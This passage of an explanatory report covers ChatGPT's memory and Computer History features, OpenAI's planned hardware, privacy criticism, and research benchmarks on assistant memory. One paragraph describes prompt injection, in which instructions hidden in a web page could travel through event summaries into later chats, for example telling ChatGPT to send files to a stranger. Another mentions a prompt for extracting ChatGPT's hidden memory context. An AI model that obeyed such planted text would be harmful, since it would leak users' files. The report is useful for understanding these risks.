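A system that records actions can miss different things from one that records pictures. Suppose the runner spends ten minutes watching a video of a physiotherapist demonstrating knee exercises. Chronicle might have captured several frames. Computer History would record that she opened the page, plus any text the browser passes to the accessibility system, but it may record little else because she may not touch the keyboard again until the video ends. A written event stream is easier to search than pictures, though, and Tarre reports that the new system uses fewer tokens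 than Chronicle.

Both designs delete the raw material and keep a summary. If the runner compares knee supports on Tuesday, the summary might list the models she looked at, or it might record only that she was shopping for sports equipment. By Friday the event files are gone. ChatGPT may be able to revisit the shop's website, but the page may have changed, and ChatGPT can't recover a detail the summary left out.

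Computer History also covers only the time spent at the computer. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week. If they work on a Mac for 40 of those hours, the feature would cover a little over a third of their waking time, even with every app included.

### What critics objected to, and how OpenAI responded

Microsoft had met strong opposition to a similar idea. In May 2024 it announced Recall, which would take screenshots at intervals so that people could find anything they had seen on a Windows PC. The AI Economy, a newsletter by the journalist Ken Yeung, reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it "a dangerous honeypot for hackers". Microsoft delayed the release by another year. A security researcher later claimed to have extracted data from Recall, but Microsoft denied that this was a flaw.

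Chronicle caused much less alarm than Recall, which Yeung attributed to its small audience. Microsoft had presented Recall as a main selling point of a new class of PCs, while OpenAI offered Chronicle as an optional experiment inside a tool for programmers. Yet Chronicle was riskier in one respect, because it sent selected screenshots to OpenAI, whereas Recall processes them on the user's computer. Yeung argued that this gives attackers another target and raises questions about who has custody of the data and whether a court could demand it.

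Computer History addresses part of this criticism. It no longer collects screenshots, it lets users choose which apps to include, and it stays off until they turn it on. But it still sends events to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI promises not to keep the events or train on them, which users have to take on trust. The raw files can stay on the Mac for 48 hours, eight times as long as Chronicle kept its screenshots, though a list of actions will often reveal less than a picture of the screen.

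The notes also remain unencrypted, so other programs running under the same Mac account may be able to read them. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) reported a related problem two years earlier, when the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found the app's conversations stored without protection on the computer. He wrote a small program to show how easily other software could display them, and OpenAI then updated the app. With Computer History, OpenAI discloses the weakness in advance. Plain text lets users read and edit what the system has written about them, but a single malicious program could find weeks of someone's activity already summarised.

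The remaining technical risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to an AI in material it will read. A web page might contain text telling ChatGPT to send files to a stranger. In an ordinary chat, the user has to bring the page into the conversation, but with Computer History, opening the page may be enough for the text to enter an event file, then a summary, and then the context of a later, unrelated chat. OpenAI warns that the feature increases this risk, but users still have to guess which pages are dangerous.

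No harm was known when the feature launched. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, classes the feature as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but has not happened. An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

### The devices OpenAI plans to build

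Software on a Mac has no access to a conversation in the kitchen unless someone records it. In the December interview, Altman described devices that would be aware of their surroundings. OpenAI is developing them with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and bought his start-up, io Products, for $6.5 billion.

OpenAI's first device is a portable speaker without a screen, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). It reportedly has a rechargeable battery, a camera for understanding its surroundings, and parts that move on their own to make it seem alive. It would run on ChatGPT and become more personalised over time. In July MacRumors expected it to cost $200 to $300. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*, relaying an August Bloomberg report, described it as doughnut-shaped and put the price above $300.

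OpenAI originally aimed to ship its device by the end of 2026, but MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) reports that the company told a court in February that the device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. The filing was part of a trademark dispute with iyO, an audio start-up whose name is very similar to io's.

A second lawsuit could matter more. On 10 July Apple accused OpenAI and several former Apple employees of stealing trade secrets to develop OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' secrets. Shortly afterwards, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI still planned to unveil the product in 2026 and release it in 2027. But Bloomberg's Mark Gurman argued that the case was slowing the work by discouraging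 Apple engineers from applying for jobs at OpenAI and making suppliers wary.

In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. How much an injunction would affect the speaker depends on whether the speaker's design uses anything Apple can show it owns.

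Even if the speaker arrives on time, it will pick up only nearby sound. The runner could carry it from the kitchen to the bedroom, but probably wouldn't take it to the doctor's or on a 20-kilometre run. She would take a phone with her. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, expects OpenAI to start mass-producing one in the first half of 2027. He argues that only a smartphone captures a person's full situation from moment to moment, including their location, activity and communication. OpenAI is also reportedly working on smart glasses and possibly earbuds, but these are further off, and it may cancel some of them.

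These reports concern what the devices can sense, and OpenAI would decide separately what to keep. A camera that recognises the runner, adjusts its answer and discards the picture would add almost nothing to her record, while one that saves a picture every second would add a great deal.

### Gordon Bell's attempt to record everything

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft's research division, had already tried to record his whole life. He began scanning his papers in 1998, with an assistant's help, and the effort grew into a research project called MyLifeBits. His colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder built software to store and search his letters, photographs, emails, phone calls and the web pages he visited. Bell also wore SenseCam, a camera that hung from his neck and took pictures when its sensors detected a change, such as a new level of light or the warmth of a person in front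 of him.

By 2007 the archive took up about 150 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone today. Two years later, in their book *Total Recall*, Bell and Gemmell argued that complete digital records of people's lives were coming and would improve health, work and learning. In 2016 Bell told the magazine *Computerworld* that he had stopped wearing the camera because it was not adding much value to his life.

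Bell's experience is evidence that a person can record a very large part of a life and still find little use for it. That may no longer be true, because Bell had no language model that could read thousands of documents and answer a question about them. An archive that was a burden to him might be useful to the runner. But a better model doesn't remove the work of recording, and Bell had a research team and an assistant to share it.

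### Friends, paper and private thoughts

The hardest gaps to fill are more about consent than hardware. Suppose the runner wears earbuds that record her conversations, and a friend tells her on a walk that he plans to leave his job. The earbuds record his secret as well as her reply. He has no OpenAI account and has never seen a consent form, and she controls the settings that pause or delete the recording.

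OpenAI's advice for Computer History is to switch it off during communications with other people unless they have given express consent beforehand. Anyone who follows this advice with a wearable device will have gaps in their record wherever somebody objects. In a group, one objection is enough. If each of five companions would agree with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is

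$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so the runner would have to leave four such gatherings in ten unrecorded.

Recording laws differ from place to place. US federal law generally allows people to record their own conversations. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and in Germany it can be a crime to record someone's private words without permission. A device that records all day would therefore have to switch rules as its owner travels or follow the strictest ones everywhere.

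Keeping only the owner's voice would avoid the problem and satisfy a literal reading of "every word you've ever said", but the result would often be useless. If the runner says "Yes, but don't tell her before Friday", the meaning depends on what the friend said.

Written messages raise the same issue less visibly. The Apple Messages plugin can read what the friend texted to the runner, and the Google Drive connection includes files that other people have shared with her. The friend chose to text her, but he may not know that her assistant can search his messages.

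A paper letter poses no such technical problem, but somebody has to photograph it. Since 1 October, ChatGPT's phone app has been able to photograph several pages in a row and combine them into one file. That takes a minute for a doctor's letter, but it could take weeks for the contents of an attic, as Bell found with his papers. Most people won't bother with letters they don't expect to need, and the runner would have to guess in advance which ones those are. Old conversations can't be recovered this way. A person who starts recording everything at 40 and lives to 80 will have a record of half their life, plus whatever papers, pictures and files survive from the first half.

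A thought that the runner never expresses leaves nothing to record. Altman's list of things said, read, written and done doesn't include such thoughts, but "every detail" of a life surely would. Suppose she decides to give up the marathon and tells nobody. ChatGPT might notice from her health data that she has stopped running and infer the decision, but the data would look much the same if she had a cold. The closest Computer History could come is a half-expressed thought. It records typing, so it may capture a message to her coach that she deleted without sending.

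## How ChatGPT turns conversations into memories

A note takes up far less of the context window than the conversation it comes from. Suppose the marathon runner's Monday conversation was 3,000 words long, or about 4,000 tokens. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's Thinking setting accepted 128,000 tokens of input in February 2026, so about 32 such conversations would reach that limit. A note such as "training for her first marathon in October; has had knee trouble" takes up fewer than 20 tokens.

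To write that note, the software has to decide that the marathon will matter later, that a joke about the neighbour's dog won't, and that "knee trouble" is a fair summary of what the runner said. A note can also record a pattern across conversations. If she has asked for a shorter answer a dozen times, "prefers short answers" is more useful to the model than the twelve requests.

### Saved memories

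OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024 and opened it to Plus subscribers in most countries on 29 April. Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that OpenAI gave the model a tool called "bio" and a short description of how to use it. When the model sent text to the tool, the software saved it as a note and put it in the context window of later conversations. Users could read the notes in the settings and delete any of them.

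Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself", according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. The runner might therefore have had to ask ChatGPT to remember what she said about her knee.

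In practice, the model missed a lot. OpenAI admitted in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, that saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It compared the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* goes further and reports that the feature saved only what users explicitly told it to, but that claim doesn't fit the jellyfish example.

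In an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, OpenAI tried to improve when the model saves memories. It withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable.

Saved notes also went out of date because no process revisited them, and the list could fill up. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced automatic ranking, which kept the most relevant notes in use and moved the others into the background. The ranking depended partly on how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the subject. Those are imperfect signs of importance. A nut allergy mentioned once in 2024 would score low on both, although forgetting it could be dangerous. Users could raise a note's priority, but only if they noticed that it had dropped.

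### The first version of dreaming

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI gave paying users a second kind of memory, which it now calls the first version of "dreaming". A background process combined information from many of a user's chats into a description of that user. The description could include a preference mentioned only in passing, because users didn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember it.

ChatGPT received much less than a full record of past conversations, although OpenAI announced that it "references all your past conversations". Willison explained that OpenAI automatically put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one, including a dated list of recent chats with their topics and selected messages. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, relays a prompt for getting ChatGPT to print the rest. The prompt lists four headings: the user's preferences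 about responses, notable past topics, helpful insights about the user, and data on how they use ChatGPT. This evidence comes from the model's own output, which is less reliable than documentation from OpenAI.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) gave the description the unflattering name "dossier". He wanted to know what went into the context window so he could predict its effect on the model. He could read the list of saved memories, but the new description was harder to inspect, and it influenced conversations unrelated to the ones it came from.

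It could also be out of date. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily briefing based partly on memory and past chats, and warned that it might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. The two kinds of memory could also disagree. The runner's saved list might still include her marathon training after the newer description recorded that she had given it up. OpenAI later acknowledged that dreaming at this stage was not good enough to work without the saved list.

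### Going back to the original chat

A general description often leaves out details that a user later needs. If the runner asks which knee exercises ChatGPT suggested in November, the answer is in one chat, which the background process may have reduced to two words about her knee.

On 15 January 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT more reliable at finding such details for Plus and Pro subscribers. ChatGPT searches past chats for material relevant to the user's question and puts it into the context window. It shows the chat as a source, so the runner can open it and check the answer against it. In May OpenAI made the search faster and added saved memories, custom instructions and, for some subscribers, files and Gmail to the list of sources. It warned that the list might not include everything that shaped a response.

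This is a form of retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches the user's history only when doing so is likely to help with a response.

### The system of June 2026

OpenAI released a new memory architecture on 4 June 2026, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers in the US. In its evaluations, OpenAI calls the system Dreaming V3 and the 2025 version V0. Dreaming still runs in the background, but it now maintains the memory by itself instead of supplementing the saved list. The Decoder describes the result as a continuous prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Paying users also got twice as much memory capacity, though OpenAI did not give the amount in tokens. It also has not disclosed how often dreaming runs, which model it uses, or the rules for choosing which details to keep.

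Users can read an overview of the profile on a new memory summary page. They can type a correction, highlight a sentence that is wrong, or tell ChatGPT which subjects to raise and when. This answers part of Willison's complaint. But the page summarizes a memory that is itself a summary of chats, and OpenAI says the page may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. ChatGPT may therefore remember the runner's knee even if the page doesn't mention it.

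Some users preferred the list of saved memories. A reply to one of them in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, said the summary was not intended as a replacement, because users control saved memories, while the summary is an automatic overview. But the two systems are alternatives in the settings. Where both are available, a user can choose "Saved memories" to return to what OpenAI now calls the legacy experience, or "Try improved memory" to switch back.

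Users can follow changes to a list fairly easily, but they have to maintain it. A profile that is rewritten automatically needs less attention, so users may not notice when a sentence disappears.

### A trip to Singapore

OpenAI illustrates the new system with a trip to Singapore, which also shows why a memory needs to change.

A user says they will be in Singapore for work in July, with a few free days at the end, and asks for help with an itinerary. With saved memories, ChatGPT might not save the trip unless the user asks it to. Dreaming can pick it up from the conversation. It can also supply what the user revealed while planning earlier trips: they like wildlife photography, need a hotel with strong air conditioning, and prefer a quiet dinner to a crowded bar.

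In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT without memory proposes a Singapore itinerary of Marina Bay, Chinatown and a choice between gardens and a beach resort, with several meals at hawker centres, which are large food halls. With memory, it devotes a day to a bird park and a night safari. It also suggests restaurants that take reservations, because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone.

During the trip, the user writes that they are in Singapore and need dinner tonight. Their location is useful for a few days at most. ChatGPT has to prioritize it over their home address in California, but keep the address for when they return.

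After returning from Singapore, the user asks for a takeaway that is still open. A system with a stale memory still places the user in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's. The new system places the user in Portola Valley, near San Francisco, and suggests a burger restaurant there. According to OpenAI, dreaming has by then changed the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

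These examples are illustrations and don't follow one real trip, since the takeaway answer is dated 30 May, before the July visit. They also don't cover a change of plans that ChatGPT never hears about. Suppose the user's employer postpones the trip to September and the user doesn't mention it. A saved note that the user planned to travel in July would be out of date but historically accurate. If dreaming rewrites the note in the past tense because July has passed, ChatGPT's memory will contain a July trip that never happened. OpenAI does not explain how much evidence dreaming needs before it makes such a change.

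### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested the memory systems that Plus and Pro accounts had in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 system had only saved memories, the 2025 system added the first version of dreaming, and the 2026 system used Dreaming V3. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Ability | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
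| Following the user's preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Staying current as time passes | 9.4 | 52.2 | 75.1 |

The recall test uses prompts that can't be answered well without a fact from an earlier chat. In a similar example that OpenAI published, a photographer asks what they need to buy to use automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names their camera, waterproof housing and two types of flash. It recommends a specific trigger and warns that one trigger probably won't provide automatic exposure for both types of flash.

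OpenAI's example of a preference test is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas without mentioning their diet again. ChatGPT passes if it suggests vegetarian meals. A preference can also be an instruction, such as never bringing up a certain person again, or something implicit, such as wanting local results. The test of staying current uses prompts whose right answer changes over time, as in the takeaway example.

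The very low 2024 score for staying current fits the design, since a saved note stayed the same until the user or the model changed it. This ability also improved the most between 2025 and 2026, by almost 23 percentage points, but the newest system still failed about a quarter of these prompts and more than a quarter of those about preferences. OpenAI chose the tests to represent what it wants from memory, so they are a fair measure of how far the product still was from OpenAI's goals.

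The scores are a weaker measure of how the product performs for the public. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or say how many there were. Chance alone could move a score of 75 per cent by about 8 points in either direction if each test had 100 prompts, or by less than 3 if it had 1,000. The improvements are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them in either case. But OpenAI also did not say whether the same model answered the prompts for all three systems. If each system used the model current at the time, some of the gain may come from models that make better use of the same notes.

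The tests may also resemble the training. OpenAI writes that in the recall test the model "is then rewarded" for using the relevant context correctly, wording that engineers usually use for training by trial and error. A model that had practised on similar prompts would probably do better on the tests than on the untidy requests of real users. The published scores also don't show how often ChatGPT brought up a memory when it shouldn't have. Independent benchmarks test some of these points.

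### Why free users had to wait

Free users got saved memories in September 2024. In June 2025, OpenAI gave them a lightweight version of chat-history memory with short-term continuity between conversations, while paying users got a longer-term understanding. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that the June 2026 release would bring dreaming to free accounts for the first time.

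The obstacle was the amount of computing required. Saving a note takes almost no extra computing, because the model writes it during a conversation already under way. Dreaming takes more, because a model has to go through a person's chats whether or not that person ever asks a question that needs them. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users by a factor of about five.

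A made-up price shows why this matters. If dreaming cost a tenth of a cent per person per day, serving 800 million people, roughly ChatGPT's user base in late 2025, would cost

$$\$0.001 \times 800{,}000{,}000 \times 365 \approx \$292 \text{ million a year}$$

A fivefold cut would bring that down to about $58 million. Per user, either amount is trivial next to a $20 monthly subscription, but advertising or the company's own funds have to cover it for users who pay nothing.

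OpenAI has not explained where the saving came from. Its engineers may have made the same process more efficient, used a smaller model, run the model less often or given it less text to process. The company says only that the free version meets its quality standard. Its published scores are for Plus and Pro accounts, so they may not apply to free accounts.

### Deciding what is worth storing

Any memory with limited space needs a rule for what to keep, and a rule that suits one person may fail another. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob. Alice is working on her cooking over many months and wants the assistant to remember her progress, but she asks about travel only on impulse. Bob is planning his honeymoon, so he needs the assistant to remember his travel conversations but not his occasional questions about recipes. A system that treats both users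 alike will fill part of Alice's memory with her passing questions about travel.

The researchers built a benchmark called PerMem-Bench to measure the effect. They used AI models to invent 20 users, each with a different pattern of long-term projects and passing questions, and to write their conversations with an assistant. The basic version has an average of 54 sessions per user over 17 months. For each user, the researchers listed the facts that a good memory should contain, 53 on average, and how long it should keep each one. A preference has to stay until it changes, while a decision about a project has to stay at least until the project ends. The main score is

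$$\text{retention rate} = \frac{\text{sessions for which the memory held each fact}}{\text{sessions for which it should have held each fact}}$$

added up over all the facts. If the system should keep Bob's hotel budget for ten sessions but drops it after seven, that fact contributes seven out of ten.

In and colleagues tested three existing memory systems, usually with room for 200 entries. When the researchers told a system which sessions belonged to long-term projects, so that it could ignore the rest, it retained substantially more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly. The benefit was greatest when space was tight, but some remained even with room for 500 entries.

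The systems did much worse when a model had to identify which sessions mattered. GPT-5 mini, judging each session by itself, wrongly dismissed 30 per cent of those worth storing. The resulting memories were worse than if the system had applied its usual policy to every session. When GPT-5 mini instead kept a running list of the user's projects and assigned sessions to them, it missed fewer than 2 per cent of the important sessions. But it also kept 65 per cent of the unimportant ones, so it was barely selective. This method brought only marginal gains across the memory systems.

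It also adapted badly to change. Once the model had listed a subject as a project, it tended to treat later questions on that subject as part of the project, even after the user had finished it. Bob could come back from his honeymoon, ask idly about the weather in Rome, and have the system file the question with his wedding plans. Updating "you're going" to "you went" would not fix this, because it would not capture the change in how much Bob cares about travel.

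The benchmark probably exaggerates the value of ignoring whole conversations. Its designers put no important facts in the passing sessions, so a system loses nothing by skipping them. Real people sometimes mention important facts in passing. Alice might ask an idle question about a weekend away and mention that she now uses a wheelchair, which the assistant should remember for everything else. All 20 users are also synthetic. Still, ChatGPT faces the same basic difficulty, because it has to choose what to remember for hundreds of millions of people and can't ask each of them in advance what will matter. Unlike the systems in the study, it keeps the original chats unless the user deletes them, so a later search may recover a detail that dreaming missed.

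### Claude and Gemini

Rival assistants have combined the same parts differently. When Anthropic gave Claude access to past chats in 2025, the model searched them with a tool, and the user could see each search. Willison preferred this to ChatGPT's automatic insertion because it showed when and how Claude used earlier conversations. The weakness of this design is that Claude may not search when a search would help. Later that year, Anthropic added an automatic summary of past chats, with separate memories for separate projects. OpenAI had worked in the opposite order, starting with notes and a profile and then improving its search. Google also began using past chats to personalise Gemini's answers automatically in 2025. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services, where many users already had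 years of records. All three companies ended up with some mixture of a prepared description and a way to look things up.

### Summaries and "every detail"

OpenAI tells users that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". An older help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, makes the same point about chat history. For anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, it recommends saved memories, a list of notes that was OpenAI's most primitive memory system.

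This falls well short of the assistant Altman described, but "every detail" and "infinite" describe what OpenAI stores more accurately than what the model uses. ChatGPT's chat history is a nearly complete record of what a person has typed to it, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on how much of that history ChatGPT can refer to.

Much of dreaming's value comes from dropping what no longer matters and rewriting what has changed, so better dreaming doesn't bring what the model uses closer to a complete record. Suppose the runner mentioned her doctor's warning once, in the middle of a long chat about shoes. ChatGPT can probably find the sentence if she asks what the doctor said. But it may not search at all when she asks for a harder training plan, and then she may get a safe plan only if dreaming had already saved the warning.

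## "Perfect": how accurately assistants remember

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists five abilities an assistant needs to remember past chats correctly, and the table applies them to the marathon runner. Suppose she has used ChatGPT for a year. In January she said she wanted to finish in under four and a half hours. In April she reported her half-marathon time and lowered the goal to four and a quarter. She mentioned four other races only in passing, in chats about trains, blisters and rain jackets.

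| Ability | Her question | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | What was my half-marathon time? | The system never stored the time |
| Combining sessions | How many races have I run this year? | It finds three of the five |
| Knowing when | How long after the half-marathon did my knee start to hurt? | It has both events but no dates |
| Replacing what is out of date | What is my goal? | It gives January's answer |
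| Admitting a gap | What did my physiotherapist recommend? | She never mentioned one, and it invents some advice |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it overwrites January's goal with April's, it can state her current goal but can't tell her how much she lowered it. A search that finds any given race 95 per cent of the time will find all five only 77 per cent of the time, if the misses are independent. A system that always replied "You never told me that" would pass the test of admitting gaps but fail the others.

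### LongMemEval

LongMemEval became the usual test of these abilities. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between an invented user and an assistant. In the standard version, each history is about 115,000 tokens long, roughly as much as one person says in a week. The users reveal many facts indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance without saying that they have bought a car.

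In August 2024 Wu and colleagues tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT, with much shorter chat histories that people typed in. ChatGPT answered 58 per cent correctly with GPT-4o and 71 per cent with the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o got 92 per cent when it had the whole history in its context window, so most of its errors came from the memory feature. ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chats went on.

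Scores on the full test have since risen close to the maximum. *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati et al., 2026) reports 95.6 per cent for a system built at the accounting firm PwC around Claude Opus 4.6. The system keeps the original messages and a calendar of dated events, and the model can search both as often as needed. It answered every question about updated facts correctly, but only 89 per cent of those that required combining information from different sessions. Good scores no longer require a leading model. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95 per cent with a 27-billion-parameter model running locally.

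Better models also depend less on the memory system. On a sample of 116 questions, removing the calendar cut Chronos's score from 93 to 59 per cent with GPT-4o, but only from 95 to 92 per cent with Opus 4.6.

The ranking of the top systems means little. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) reports that one system answered 479 of 500 questions correctly in one run and 475 in another. The AI model that marks the answers changed three verdicts when it marked the first run again. The answer key also contains mistakes. According to Sen and colleagues, it lists one user as having led two projects, although more than three appear in the history. Chanhnourack, who develops the system commercially, also tuned it on the same 500 questions, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

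At 95.6 per cent accuracy, someone who asked one such question a day would get a wrong answer about every three weeks. That memory would be very useful, but not perfect. Real histories may also be harder than the test. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of LongMemEval's questions need evidence from no more than two sessions. The test's successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), has histories of more than 100 million tokens, but they record AI agents' work on websites, not a person's chats.

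### Memories that are no longer true

Uddin and colleagues built a benchmark called Memora to test whether systems stop using information that a user has changed or withdrawn. They simulated ten professionals talking to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions, or about 22 a day, which is very heavy use. More than a third of the changes to what the assistant should know are updates or deletions.

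Memora marks an answer down for including outdated facts. The score for each question is

$$\max\left(0,\ P - \frac{N_f}{N_p + N_f}\,(1 - A)\right)$$

where $P$ is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes and $A$ is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. $N_p$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of current and outdated facts on the marking list. Suppose the runner asks for a summary of her training plan, and the list has four current facts and two outdated ones. An answer with three of the current facts and one outdated one scores $0.75 - \tfrac{2}{6} \times 0.5 \approx 0.58$. A test that only looked for the current facts would give it 0.75.

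The researchers tested six memory systems and four models without one, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the quarterly histories, GPT-5.2 scored 23 out of 100 for remembering, 53 for recommendations and 1 for reasoning, such as working out how much of a budget is left. The best memory systems scored 41 for remembering, 46 for recommendations and 11 for reasoning.

These scores probably understate what a good product could do in late 2026. The longer histories did not fit in the models' context windows, so much of the information never reached the models. The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers. The trend over time is more informative. As the histories grew from a week to a quarter, the memory systems' average penalty for outdated facts rose from 18 to 29.5 points, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks.

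In Memora, the user explicitly changes or withdraws a fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler problem, in which new information makes an old memory invalid without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg months later. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should realise that they have.

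The benchmark has 400 such cases, and the researchers tested each in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that took it for granted, and made a practical request that depended on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 55 per cent of the tests and GPT-5.4 passed 16 per cent. Such a wide gap between two leading models of early 2026 suggests that the ability depends heavily on how developers train a model, and later models may do much better.

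Gemini's results also varied with the wording of the question. In the easier cases, where both statements were about the same thing, such as the user's home city, it recognised the change 92 per cent of the time when asked directly, but objected only 30 per cent of the time when the question assumed the old fact. In the harder cases, like the broken leg, the figures were 69 and 14 per cent. A model could therefore suggest a meal when the runner on crutches asks what to eat before Sunday's long run, even though it would have answered correctly if she had asked whether she was fit to run.

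### Memories that conflict

Even when every memory is up to date, the record sometimes doesn't settle the question. The runner may like to train alone on weekdays and with friends at weekends, then ask for a training session without naming the day. She may have taken up and dropped strength training three times. Or she may say she runs 50 kilometres a week while her watch records 35.

In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) created 541 cases of these three kinds, based on 40 invented people. Because no case had a single correct answer, two AI judges scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the record. The five models tested were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and the much older GPT-4o. Even when given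 all the relevant memories, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20.

Every model did worst at asking for the missing information. Habits that kept changing were the hardest kind of conflict. The models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the history faithfully, but only about 0.7 to 1 for confidence. In a typical failure, a model would accurately describe the runner's three abandoned attempts at strength training, then give her a fourth plan as if she were sure to keep to it.

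Simple rules don't solve this. Following the most recent memory works only if her latest phase lasts. Following the majority of memories produced a tie in 28 per cent of the cases where a preference depended on context. All three models that Yang and colleagues retested expressed more appropriate confidence when they first decided whether to commit, ask, check or suggest a trial, and only then wrote an answer.

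### Predicting what real people will do

The people in Memora, STALE and Yang's study are invented. The MemoryCD benchmark is built from real Amazon reviews, but it tests prediction instead of recall. It covers 12 product categories, though its most detailed results come from four.

How much a memory helped depended on its subject. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict users' ratings of home and kitchen products without any history, its predictions were off by an average of 0.43 stars. With the same users' electronics reviews, the error fell to 0.30. Their book reviews helped much less. Combining book, electronics and personal care reviews gave GPT-5's best rankings, but the electronics reviews alone often gave the most accurate ratings.

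The tests cover models of different ages:

| Test | Newest models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Claude Opus 5, grok-4.6 | 96 per cent |
| Memora, quarterly | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 41 for remembering, 53 for recommendations, 11 for reasoning |
| STALE | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 per cent for a model alone, 68 with a special memory system |
| Conflicting memories | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 15 out of 20 |
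| MemoryCD | GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 | No overall score |

None of these results covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, or ChatGPT's dreaming system, which scored 71 to 83 per cent on OpenAI's own tests.

### How memories go wrong

A summary can leave out the detail that a later question needs. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that turn conversations into notes or summaries with a plain search of the original messages. On LongMemEval, the plain search scored 78 per cent and the best memory system 64. Part of that gap came from the plain search's better search tool. When both used the same tool and could give the model the same amount of text, the plain search still led by 73 per cent to 69.

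The researchers then removed the search step on a second benchmark, BEAM-100K, by giving the model exactly the notes that came from the relevant messages. With notes from four of the six systems, the model still did much worse than with the original messages, which suggests that details were lost when the notes were written. The other two systems had kept nearly everything, but their scores fell by 21 to 22 points when they had to find the right notes themselves.

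Building the notes also took from 6 minutes to more than three and a half hours per LongMemEval history. Their one clear advantage was in admitting gaps, where the best note-based system scored 15 points higher on BEAM-100K. The study mostly used a small open model, Qwen3-30B, both to write the notes and to answer, and a stronger model might lose less.

Search can also miss information the system has kept. Chanhnourack traces a LongMemEval question about how many different doctors the user has visited. The answer is three, and the evidence is in three of the user's 45 sessions. Searches by meaning and by keyword both missed all three sessions, and a simple version of the system replied that the user had recorded no doctor's visits. A wider search included them near the bottom of its selection, and the model then answered correctly. The model also had to work out that two mentions of Dr Patel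 meant one doctor, and that a colonoscopy the user was only considering didn't count as a visit.

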